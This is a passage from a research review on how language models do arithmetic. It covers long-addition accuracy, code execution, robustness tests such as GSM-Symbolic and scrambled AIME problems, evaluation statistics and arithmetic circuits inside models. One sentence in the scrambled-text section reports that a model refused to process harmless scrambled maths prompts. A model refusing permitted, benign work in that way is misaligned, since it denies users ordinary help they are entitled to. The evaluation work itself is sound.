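| 50 | 10 | 82% | 82% |
| 100 | 20 | 67% | 35% |
| 250 | 50 | 36% | 7% |

When errors accumulate, a model looks perfectly robust up to a certain length and then fails quickly. Both findings could be right, because Bie and colleagues tested independence on sums that all had 15 close carries and were typically about 75 digits long. Their result doesn't show that p stays the same at other lengths. If p rises with length, errors within one sum can look independent while accuracy falls faster than (1 − p)ⁿ predicts.

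### Letting the model run code

Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the exception to the decline in Bie and colleagues' study. It usually wrote a short Python script and reported the result. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or copied the tool's answer incorrectly.

A circuit for addition explains almost nothing about this system's high accuracy, because Python does the adding. The accuracy depends on whether the model decides to run code, copies two long numbers into the script correctly and copies the result back correctly. Copying 100 digits takes many steps, and a model can lose track of its position along the way.

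### Long sums on newer models

The models in the Google study are no longer the newest. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand tested ten language models, most of them much newer, on sums of up to 1,000 digits, with 20 problems per length and a limit of 32,768 tokens per response. The paper mentions no tools for these models. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 20, with reasoning on:

| Model | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
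|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The first three models also solved every 10-digit and 30-digit sum. 100-digit addition is no longer a clear weakness for them, although a model that answers 20 out of 20 correctly could have a true error rate of up to about 14%.

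Most of the open models' failures, and 8 of Gemini's 11 failures at 1,000 digits, came from running out of tokens. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 failed, they finished well within the token limit. Their wrong answers had between 1 and 637 wrong digits but otherwise looked just like their correct ones.

Mohsenvand did not run the frontier models with reasoning off or with code, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement since GPT-5 comes from longer reasoning and how much from better single passes.

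### Word problems

A written step can also change the format of a word problem. Once a model has rewritten the story about 226 atlases as "226 − 68", it can finish the problem with whatever circuit it uses for digits, and the arithmetic no longer depends on the story's wording. The model can also send the expression to a calculator.

Some models would benefit a great deal from using a calculator. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) asked models for the formula that solves a grade-school problem, then had them apply it to a matching problem with new numbers. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of 214 problems. It then solved 181 of those 191 with ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the largest number had 13 digits. With a calculator, it would presumably have solved most of the other 101.

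A calculator doesn't help a model that misunderstands a word problem. Mohsenvand trained the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B to call an exact arithmetic tool during a conversation. The trained model wrote the correct calculation for 92.8% of a set of simple word problems, but it scored 49.1% on 1,069 problems from GSM8K, compared with 54.9% for the original model. It also did worse on problems for which it never called the tool, so the training itself had weakened its reasoning.

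A change in wording can also affect the steps themselves, as with the models that flipped in Han and colleagues' tests even though they could write out solutions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, explain why more steps need not solve this. In their mathematical model, each step depends on the previous step and on the original question. After K steps, a change in the question can alter the output by at most

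[A γᴷ + C (1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ)] × (size of the change).

Here γ is the share of an earlier disturbance that survives each step, C is how much the question adds each time the model rereads it, and A is the initial effect. With invented values of γ = 0.5, C = 0.2 and A = 1, the factor in brackets falls from 0.70 after one step to 0.42 after five, but never below 0.40. This limit assumes that γ is below 1. The theory isn't specific to arithmetic.

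### Each step still needs a reliable single pass

An obvious objection to this view is that it doesn't explain how the model gets each written step right. If a model adds two 1,000-digit numbers column by column and its errors are independent, it must get each column right about 99.995% of the time to solve 95% of the sums. The digit-position circuits that researchers found in Llama models could be part of the explanation for how a single forward pass computes 4 + 5 + 1 so reliably.

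Mohsenvand's main experiment separates what the model does in a single pass from the rest of the procedure. An ordinary program lays out the sum in columns and shows Qwen3.5-0.8B one column at a time as an image of three cells. The model reads two digits and a carry and outputs the result, and the program moves to the next column. With other operations included, there are only 2,446 possible images. The model handled 12 of them correctly before training and all of them afterward. It then solved all 220 problems in the comparison, including the 1,000-digit sums.

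The model reads only one of these 2,446 images at each step, so checking them all proves that its steps will be right for problems of any length. Such a check can't prove the same for ordinary written reasoning, because there the model can read everything it has written so far at each step. Mohsenvand proves that a network may then pass any finite set of tests and still fail on a longer problem.

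Mohsenvand also examined the model's internal activity during single steps. Shifting the activity after layer 20 of 24 towards the average for another answer changed the output to that answer in 79 of 80 addition steps. The same shift at any point up to layer 15 had no effect. This helps to explain how the model adds one column, but the outside program is what keeps the columns aligned over 1,000 digits.

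Without such a program, a model has to keep track of which digit it is working on. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on plain addition varied so erratically with the length of the numbers that Raju and Netrapalli's formula did not fit it at all. The formula did fit when they told the model to split the numbers into lists of digits and follow a fixed procedure. They suspect that the model had been choosing different methods for different lengths. For multiplication, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place by writing the numbers as polynomials. It then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with a plain prompt.

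### Whether the answer comes from the steps

A model can also write steps and then not use them. Barman and colleagues tested open models on sums of 5 to 50 digits, with the models' built-in reasoning modes off. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B solved 26% when it answered directly, 14% when the researchers asked for a step-by-step calculation, and 39% when they gave it an exact rule and asked it to record every step.

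However, the recorded steps were mostly wrong. The carries were correct about half the time, which is no better than always writing the same digit. On 55,900 + 40,560, the steps led to 100,000, but the model gave the correct answer, 96,460. Only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the result of its steps. It must have found most of the others another way, so the ability to add in direct passes remains the more likely explanation for this model.

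Dalton's experiments on Olmo 3 7B suggest the opposite. He compared versions of the model from three successive stages of post-training. Written steps produced a statistically significant gain only in the last version, which had undergone reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The gain was 6.2 percentage points. He then gave each version the steps that another had written. All three versions did best with steps from the last one. Much of the benefit therefore came from the text itself, regardless of which version read it.

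Dalton also tried to change the carries inside the network. He could decode them from the model's activity with probes, but when he swapped in activity from a problem with the opposite carry, none of 64 attempts produced the answer that the new carry should give. A more flexible method succeeded in 12.5% of cases in the last version. He may have intervened in the wrong places. But if the model takes its carries from the text it has written, a later step can read them from that text again, and researchers studying the circuit would have to change both the written and the internal carry.

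## Which tests can show that a model is robust

A model that adds 100-digit numbers without a mistake may still fail a short word problem when someone inserts an irrelevant sentence. Each robustness test covers one kind of change, and its result holds only for that kind. A test can also help to choose between the four explanations, but only if its result is inconsistent with at least one of them.

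### Seven ways to change a problem

Researchers change arithmetic problems in seven main ways. The table applies each of them to the library that owns 226 atlases and lends out 68:

| Change | Example | Results that count against a view |
|---|---|---|
| Names and phrasing | A school owns 226 maps and lends out 68 | Failure counts against written steps, which should lead to the same 226 - 68 |
| Number format | two hundred twenty-six atlases | Failure counts against one general rule for all formats |
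| New numbers | 431 atlases, 57 lent out | Success counts against stored answers, and patchy failure against a general rule |
| Larger numbers | 226,418 atlases, 68,907 lent out | Success counts against stored answers, and sudden failure against a general rule |
| Irrelevant sentence | The library also owns 40 globes | Failure counts against written steps, which should leave the globes out |
| Scrambled text | A yrarbil snwo 622 sesalta | Success counts against reliance on familiar text |
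| Contradictory premise | It lends out 68 and has 200 left | The answer 158 counts against written steps, which should expose the conflict |

Few of these results are decisive. A model that fails on number words may have a general rule for subtraction but convert the words into numbers badly, and one that fails after an irrelevant sentence may choose the wrong subtraction but carry it out correctly. A test that separates a general rule from a collection of partial rules needs bare arithmetic problems with new or larger numbers, which the model must answer in a single pass. Most published tests use word problems and let models write steps, so their results are mainly evidence about training exposure and written steps.

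The contradictory premise is a special case because it changes the correct response, so it tests what Stolfo and colleagues call sensitivity.

### New names and numbers in old problems

Two benchmarks from 2024, both based on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, set the pattern for later work. One of them, GSM-Plus, has eight kinds of variant, made by changing or deleting numbers, inserting sentences and rewriting problems (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*). Because its questions are fixed, later models may have seen them in training.

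Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, avoided this by turning 100 problems into templates. A template replaces the names and numbers with variables and sets conditions on them, for example that the answer must be a whole number. The researchers generated 50 versions of each template, or 5,000 problems, and tested 25 models, which saw eight solved examples and wrote out their steps. They also made harder versions with two extra clauses and versions with one irrelevant clause. The table gives the accuracy of five models in percent:

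| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Extra clauses make the calculation longer, so scores on those problems measure difficulty rather than robustness. Changing only the names hardly lowered the average scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Mirzadeh and colleagues list the same 74.6% for the base version of Llama 3 8B, which solved only 61% of the original problems, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error.

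GSM-Symbolic measures how much a model's accuracy varies across versions of the same problems, as well as its average accuracy. The paper divides its 5,000 problems into 50 sets, each with one version of every template. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy differed by more than 12 percentage points between its best and worst sets, which the paper interprets as a sign of fragile reasoning.

Chance alone could produce a spread this large. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n problems is

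√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 100 problems at 90% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 points, so a model with a true accuracy of 90% may well score anywhere from 84% to 96%. At Gemma's 79.1%, the formula gives 4.1 points. The actual standard deviation across the 50 sets was only 3.0 points, and 50 random draws with that deviation typically span about 13 points. Error bars from this formula may be too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*.

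Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the formula treats every answer as the toss of a weighted coin. A student who understands 90 of 100 problems should solve the same 90 each time, whatever the names in them, and would show no spread. Gemma's spread is no larger than chance would produce, but it is larger than a perfectly consistent solver would show.

### Whether the drop was real

The fall in average accuracy is also disputed. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact when they tested the fall, although that score has a standard error of about 3 points. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argue for a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under those assumptions.

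Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. Their analysis takes into account that some templates are harder than others:

log-odds of a correct answer = average level + template's own level + effect of being a new version.

Eight of the 20 models showed a significant effect when tested individually, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Five of those eight showed no significant effect with any of four other prompts, two of which had the model write a Python function instead of calculating. For these five, rewording the prompt removed the effect just as using Python did, so poor arithmetic is not the only possible cause. With only 100 originals, the test could also miss a real drop of a few points.

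Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. Długosz and colleagues measure a problem's load by adding the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. For 226 and 68, the load is 2.35 + 1.83 = 4.18, compared with 2.32 for 26 and 8. When they accounted for load, half of the significant cases were no longer significant.

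Small differences in calculation accuracy can add up over several steps. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma's written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a problem takes four calculations, the chance of getting all four right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. That would explain about 2 points of Gemma's 8-point drop.

Giving a model a calculator may not make it robust to larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues cite experiments with GSM-Ranges, a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers, in which models also chose wrong steps more often, an error that a calculator does not correct.

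### Irrelevant sentences

GSM-Symbolic found the largest drops in accuracy when problems included irrelevant clauses. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every sum they wrote was correct, so the mistake is not evidence of how either model adds.

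Some supposedly irrelevant clauses may mislead people too. The LessWrong post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Since the original problems with irrelevant clauses are not public, Opus wrote 945 new ones. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked the clauses and kept only the 117 problems whose clauses it judged truly irrelevant. One rejected clause mentioned that the items had cost €12 each last month, which left two possible prices. On the 117 problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

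The rerun is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original drop, but it does not show that newer models ignore every irrelevant sentence. The judge was a language model, so it may have rejected the sentences that confuse language models, whether or not they would confuse a person. As the judge, Opus kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, though the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

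Sun and colleagues inserted sentences from outside the problem, some with numbers and some without. They began with one sentence and went up to twice as many as the problem originally had:

| Model | Original | One, no number | One, with number | Twice as many, no numbers | Twice as many, with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.4% | 97.0% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 96.1% | 94.3% | 95.2% | 92.2% |
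| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1% | 94.0% | 84.5% | 90.2% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.3% | 75.9% | 71.3% | 70.0% | 32.1% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that models are especially sensitive to irrelevant numbers. But the inserted sentences without numbers came from a list of 20 general facts, while those with numbers came from other GSM8K problems and read more like part of the task. In one case, o3 correctly found that Scotland had 44 unmanned ruined castles, then used the inserted sentences to work out a payment plan and count paintball guns. A cleaner test would compare the same sentence with and without its number.

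### Scrambled text

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition problems in 13 reversible ways, without changing the numbers or the mathematics. Some changes reverse the letters of each word, some mix two problems together, and others write the text along a winding path through a grid. The prompt explains the rule where the model needs it, and the model has to restore the text and then solve the problem.

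GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. The open models' accuracy fell much more, by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for the 7-billion-parameter Nemotron. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled prompts. The average counts such refusals as failures, although they don't show whether a model can do the mathematics.

Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth in horizontal lines, but 65% when the same text ran up and down in columns. Qwen's accuracy fell from 16% to about 1%.

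A high score on this test is hard to explain by familiarity with the text as presented, because few training documents arrange competition problems in winding columns. The model might still recognise the problem after restoring the text and repeat a memorised solution. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed to restore the text or reached the limit of 32,000 tokens before it finished.

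Golikov and colleagues therefore also gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. In the models whose attention the researchers measured, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers still went to the earlier problems while the model worked on the last one. The study suggests that the text a model has already written can hinder later steps as well as help them, though it doesn't show that attention to the earlier problems caused the errors.

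### Robust and spurious labels

Average accuracy can hide a complete failure on one kind of change. An alternative is to judge each problem by the change that most reduces the model's performance. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, set up a competition in which entrants receive a model and an olympiad problem it solves, and must predict whether the model will also solve changed versions. The organisers use seven kinds of change: rephrasing, renaming, a new subject, a distracting sentence, typos, expert edits that preserve the answer, and expert edits that leave the problem without a solution.

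Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, give the rule for the labels, which they checked against all 82 published cases. If a₀ is the model's accuracy on the original and a_f its accuracy on family f, the worst-case drop is

D = the largest value of (a₀ − a_f) over all families.

Only problems with a₀ = 1 receive a label. The model is labeled robust on a problem if D is at most 0.10 and spurious if D is at least 0.25. Problems with D between these values receive no label.

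For example, suppose a model always solves the original problem and scores 100%, 100%, 95%, 95%, 90% and 90% on the first six families, but only 20% on the versions without a solution. The average drop is about 16 points, but D is 0.80 and the label is "spurious". Without the last family, D would be 0.10 and the label would be "robust".

The worst of seven scores is also likely to be low by chance. A model might have the same 90% chance of solving each version of a problem, in a test that makes ten attempts at each. It would then have a 35% chance of solving the original all ten times, which would make the problem eligible. Each of the seven families would have a 7% chance of seven or fewer correct answers, which is enough for a spurious label. The chance that at least one family falls this low is 1 − 0.93⁷, or about 40%, even though none of the changes has any effect. Štefánik and colleagues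 plan to exclude unclear cases, which should reduce the number of spurious labels.

The examples of failures in newer models raise the same question. GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 60% on one rephrased problem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 60% to 30% on another problem with added typos. All the scores are multiples of 10%, which suggests ten attempts per version. If Gemini's true accuracy was 45% on both versions, its two scores would differ by three or more correct answers about a quarter of the time.

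### When the problem has no solution

The unsolvable versions strongly influence the labels. Ishraq and colleagues found that they were the decisive family in 43% of cases on olympiad problems, while surface changes such as typos rarely mattered. The 43% figure comes from only seven problems. On MATH, an easier set of competition problems, a change of subject lowered accuracy by at least 25 points in 86% of the cases.

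They also tested two small models on competition problems with an added contradiction. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B pointed out the contradiction in none of 274 attempts and gave the original problem's answer in 44%. Qwen3.5-4B used up its 16,000 tokens in 79% of its attempts. Both models wrote long solutions without checking whether the premises were consistent, which suggests that writing out steps does not automatically catch such errors. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also cites studies in which models trained to reason at length were worse than others at recognising unanswerable questions.

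Familiarity with a problem may make a model less likely to detect contradictions. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-4B detected contradictions in 23% of attempts on the most predictable fifth of problems, measured by how well it predicted their text, and in 39% of attempts on the least predictable fifth. Among problems of similar length, the relationship was weaker and no longer clearly different from zero.

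Sun and colleagues deleted the final question from a set of problems. Models still gave the original answer in 20% to 37% of cases, which the researchers take as a sign of memorisation. But some of these answers may be reasonable guesses. If a story says what Josh paid for a house, what he spent on repairs and how much its value rose, most readers would expect a question about his profit. A human control group would show how often people can guess the missing question.

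### Predicting robustness from inside the model

The competition comes close to the standard an explanation of robustness should meet, because entrants must predict failures before seeing them. Ishraq and colleagues trained linear probes to predict how long one model would reason about a problem from another model's activity on the prompt. They then predicted that models would be robust on easier problems. These predictions were right for 28 of 34 labelled cases, compared with 24 for a rule based only on problem length and 18 for always giving the same prediction for each model.

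The relationship reversed on MATH, where harder problems were more often robust. Shifting Qwen's activations along the probe's direction also did not change the length of its reasoning. The probe therefore detects something that correlates with robustness on one set of problems, but it does not identify a mechanism that produces robustness.

### Flips that happen without any change

Han and colleagues counted flips between right and wrong answers on 677 pairs of problems. Such counts need a baseline, because a model's answer can also flip when it attempts exactly the same text twice. If a model solves each of 100 items 90% of the time, we would expect two attempts at each item to produce 9 losses (right, then wrong) and 9 gains (wrong, then right), with no change in average accuracy.

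If the model instead always solves 90 items and never solves the other 10, its accuracy is also 90%, but a rerun produces no flips. Average accuracy can't distinguish the two cases. Some tests avoid random variation by having the model always choose its most probable token. Reruns then give nearly identical answers, but a trivial edit can still flip an item if two answers are almost equally probable.

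Counting flips in both directions also makes a test more sensitive. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 originals and 82 of the changed versions. If these were two unrelated sets of problems, the drop of 8 points would be only 1.6 times its standard error, too little to rule out chance. With paired problems, the result depends on the flips:

| Losses | Gains | Net drop | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
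|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 points | 4% |
| 18 | 10 | 8 points | 18% |

This calculation is McNemar's test. If the change has no systematic effect, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Ten losses and two gains are good evidence of harm. In the other case, the model is less consistent overall, but there is only weak evidence that the change made it worse.

### A minimum protocol

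A test that avoids these problems needs at least six things:

1. **Paired items.** Compare each changed problem with its own original, and report refusals and unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.
2. **A rerun of the unchanged problem.** Use the same settings and repeat it often enough to estimate how many flips occur without any change. If 10% of solved items fail on a rerun and 15% fail after a change of names, the names account for about 5 points.
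3. **Several versions of each item.** Treat the versions of one template as a group when calculating error bars. Fifty versions of 100 templates are not 5,000 independent problems, because a hard template tends to be hard in all its versions.
4. **Freshly generated numbers.** Draw them after the model's training has ended, so that the model cannot have memorised the finished problems.
5. **Flips in both directions.** Report losses and gains as well as the net change. If the result is a worst-case drop, apply the same rule to repeated runs of the original to see how often chance alone produces a failure.
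6. **A check that difficulty has not changed.** Compare the size of the numbers, the carries and borrows, and the number of steps. For word problems, have people solve both versions, and discard any pair whose changed version they read in more than one way.

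## Whether one circuit serves when the wording changes

A model that solves 226 - 68 but fails on "two hundred twenty-six minus sixty-eight" may have a separate, weaker procedure for words, or a single procedure that the words fail to activate. Two studies from 2026 examined models' internals to find out which, and their results seem to disagree. De Varda and colleagues found that digits and number words mostly recruit different neurons. Naganna and colleagues found a set of neurons shared across digits, code and stories, and concluded that arithmetic is largely the same at the neuron level whatever the format.

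### Digits and number words in 13 models

De Varda and colleagues tested 13 base models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 additions and subtractions. The problems had two or three terms and were written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Each model first saw one solved example in the same format as the problem.

They paired every problem with a version that had its signs flipped, such as 226 - 68 with 226 + 68, and recorded the model's own answers to both. They then used attribution patching to score each MLP neuron at the last position by how strongly it shifts the model's output toward one answer over the other. Because the score uses the model's own answers rather than the correct ones, it works even in a format where the model is usually wrong. The top 1% of neurons on digit problems form the digit circuit, and the circuits for the other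 formats are defined the same way.

The overlap between two circuits is the number of neurons in both, divided by the number in at least one:

| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 |

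Models more often solve the formats that overlap more with the digit circuit. The last column compares the 13 models, and in English and Spanish, models with more overlap tend to be more accurate. With so few models, these correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.92 for English and includes zero for Italian. Several of the models also come from the same family, so the 13 are not independent.

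### How large is an overlap of 0.145?

Two random sets, each containing 1% of the neurons, would share 0.01% of all neurons and together cover 1.99%, so their overlap would be 0.01/1.99, or about 0.005. The overlap between digits and English words is almost 30 times as large.

An overlap of 0.145 still leaves most of the two circuits separate. If each circuit had 1,000 neurons, they would share about 253, because 253/(2,000 − 253) ≈ 0.145. For Spanish the number would be about 145, and for Italian about 129.

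The random sets are a lenient baseline because some neurons probably matter whenever the next token is a number. Those neurons would appear in both circuits even if they did no arithmetic. A better baseline would be the overlap with the circuit for a task that uses the same numbers but needs no calculation.

An overlap of 1 is also an unrealistic upper limit. Attribution scores are noisy, so even two halves of the digit problems would give somewhat different circuits. If a model answers in words, it has to write "one" where it would otherwise write "158", so the neurons that help choose the token would differ even if the subtraction were the same. Because the paired problems differ only in their signs, the method may also miss shared neurons that only represent one of the numbers.

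### An idle circuit predicts failure

De Varda and colleagues also asked whether the digit circuit predicts which individual problems a model will solve. For each problem in words, they added up the attribution scores of the circuit's neurons. This sum, called the loading, estimates how much of the model's preference for its own answer comes from the circuit.

Problems that the models solved had higher loadings. The median correlation between loading and success was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. Accuracy was close to zero when the digit circuit was idle (low loading) and better but hard to predict when it was active (high loading), so loading predicts failure more reliably than success.

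This asymmetry would be expected if the circuit were one necessary stage among several. If a model misread "sixty-eight" as 86, for example, the digit circuit could still subtract correctly and produce 140, giving a high loading and a wrong answer. Low loadings might also go with failure simply because the model does not calculate at all, but repeats a number from the prompt or continues with ordinary text. Such failures can be recognized without examining the circuit.

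The researchers checked that the result did not depend on the approximation in attribution patching. They copied the activity of the whole digit circuit from each original problem into its sign-flipped version and measured how far the model's preference moved back. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, the model again tended to solve the problems where its preference moved furthest. Random neurons predicted success much less well.

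For Llama-3.1-8B, they compared the loading with other predictors of success. One was entropy, which is high when the model is unsure and spreads its probabilities over many possible next tokens. They also tested two linear probes, trained on 2,000 problems written in digits to predict whether the model would be right. The loading did at least as well as either probe, but training the probes on some problems written in words might have reversed the result. In English, the loading explained 11.0% of the variation in success and entropy explained 11.9%. In Spanish, entropy was a much better predictor, explaining 20.4% compared with 5.3% for the loading.

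When the researchers chose problems so that the same model was 80% accurate in each format, a circuit from any format predicted success in all the others, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. For example, the Italian circuit predicted which digit problems the model would solve. This favours a common mechanism that each format engages to a different degree, rather than one specific to digits.

A digit circuit derived only from problems the model got wrong did not predict success in English (−0.05, compared with 0.38 for the circuit derived from correct answers). Part of the difference may be noise, since the first circuit came from 400 problems and the second from 1,600, but the result suggests that a circuit search needs a format the model handles well.

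### Shared neurons in digits, code and stories

Naganna and colleagues changed the text around the numbers, but in all three formats Llama-3-8B has to produce the same single token, such as 158, at the last position. They ranked neurons separately for each format, using only problems the model solved in that format, and then looked for neurons that were near the top in all three rankings.

For addition, they found 784 such neurons in Llama-3-8B. They had kept the top 200 in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 per format, so the shared ones would be about a quarter of each set. Three random sets of that size would share less than one neuron on average. The two studies' results are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. About a quarter of the top neurons for digits are also top neurons for English words in one study, and for both code and stories in the other.

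The overlap was greatest when the researchers took only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer from each format, and it shrank as they added more, so the most important neurons are the most widely shared.

To find out what these neurons do, they ran two tests:

- In the keep-only test, they ablated all the other neurons in the late layers. For addition and subtraction, the model's score came close to normal when they drew the shared neurons from the top 100 to 500 per layer. Multiplication and division recovered more slowly.
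- In the knockout test, they ablated only the shared neurons. The score fell quickly, whereas ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Neither test changed any attention heads or any layers before layer 16, so the model could still process the story, map "lends out" to subtraction and move 226 and 68 to the last position as usual. The tests show that formats share neurons in the last stage of the process, but they don't show whether formats share the earlier stages.

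Judging by their heuristic labels, the shared neurons also do similar things in each format. For one operator, 53.9% of them received exactly the same labels in all three formats, about ten times what random labels would give. For the other three operators, the share was 20% to 25%, still far above chance. Many neurons thus kept some labels and changed others.

### Repairs that may carry the answer

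Naganna and colleagues took problems that Llama-3-8B solved when they were written in code or as a story but failed when they were written in digits. They copied the activity of the shared neurons at the last position from the successful run into the failing one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

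Another possible reason the repair works is that it simply pastes in the answer, 158. The copied activity comes from layers 16 to 31, and in all three formats a probe can read the answer in most cases from layer 19 onwards, so the successful run may have finished the subtraction by then.

An experiment by Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, shows how much depends on the layer. They took a story that amounts to 5 + 3 and copied the activity at its last position, one layer at a time, into a story that amounts to 11 - 7. In Llama-3-8B, the effect on the second story changed as they moved up through the layers:

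| Layer copied | Answer that gains probability | What the activity apparently carries |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | 18, which is 11 + 7 | The operation |
| 15–16 | 8, which is 5 + 3, while 18 loses | The operation and the numbers |
| 18 and later | 8, now at its full strength | The result |

From layer 18 on, the first story's answer replaces the one the second story required. Cheng and colleagues copied a layer's complete output, while Naganna and colleagues copied selected neurons in many layers at once. Even so, the table makes it quite plausible that most of the repaired answers were already present in the copied activations.

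A simple control would test this. Suppose the model fails on 226 - 68 in digits, and the researchers copy in activity from a successful run on 431 - 57 in code. The model should output 374 if the copied activity carries specific numbers or a finished answer, and 158 if it carries only a general signal to subtract. Naganna and colleagues describe a control with mismatched numbers of this kind, but their paper reports no result for it. The test would also require counting how often the model gives the answer to the other problem, because a low rate of correct answers would not be enough.

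The main repairs also all go from code or stories into digits. A repair from digits into number words, where models fail most, would be a harder test.

The repair shows that the later layers can use activity from one format in another. The shared neurons' output on a word problem about atlases affects the rest of the network in the same way as their output after "226 - 68 =". If the formats used entirely separate circuits, copying activity between them should have produced nonsense.

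The better evidence for a shared calculation is the group of layer-18 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found active in both plain sums and questions about months. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* shows the firing patterns of individual neurons in that layer on four tasks, and the patterns look very similar across tasks. But those tasks change what the numbers mean, and they include no stories or code.

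### How the numbers reach the last position

If the formats come together in the late layers, they could still differ in how they get there. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, looked for the smallest amount of communication between positions that Llama-3-8B needs for arithmetic. They cut the network down in three stages:

1. In layers 0 to 14, no position learns anything about the particular numbers at other positions. Each token's activity is replaced with its average over many problems of the same form, so the token 226 keeps its own value but has no information about 68.
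2. In layers 15 and 16, the last position can read from all the others. The others can't read from one another.
3. From layer 17 on, the last position works alone.

This stripped-down network kept 99.5% of the full model's correct answers on sums of three numbers. It needed few attention heads even in layers 15 and 16, where removing 59 of the 64 still left accuracy on these sums at 95.5%.

The researchers then tried the same network on other ways of asking for A + B and A - B. The numbers stayed in digits, and the full model solved about 90% or more of the problems in every format:

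| Format | Addition: correct answers kept | Subtraction: correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| A + B = | 85.4% | 98.7% |
| The sum of A and B is | 100% | 100% |
| What is the sum of A and B? | 100% | 100% |
| If you add A to B, you will get | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| A story about cookies | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| A short Python program | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The subtraction prompts use the corresponding words. After the intervention, the model still handles plain instructions but fails almost completely on stories and code. This is the largest difference between formats in any of these studies, and it occurs in the same model in which Naganna and colleagues found shared neurons.

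The two results are compatible if the formats differ in how the numbers reach the calculation. In the story, for instance, the model may first link a number to the person who owns the cookies, at a position other than the number's own, and the last position may then read it from there. In code, the model has to connect the variable in the print command to the value assigned earlier. Both would require moving information between positions before layer 15, which the stripped-down network doesn't allow. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude only that these formats need additional components. Their test doesn't show that the calculation itself is different, because the stripped-down network would also fail if the numbers never reached the calculation.

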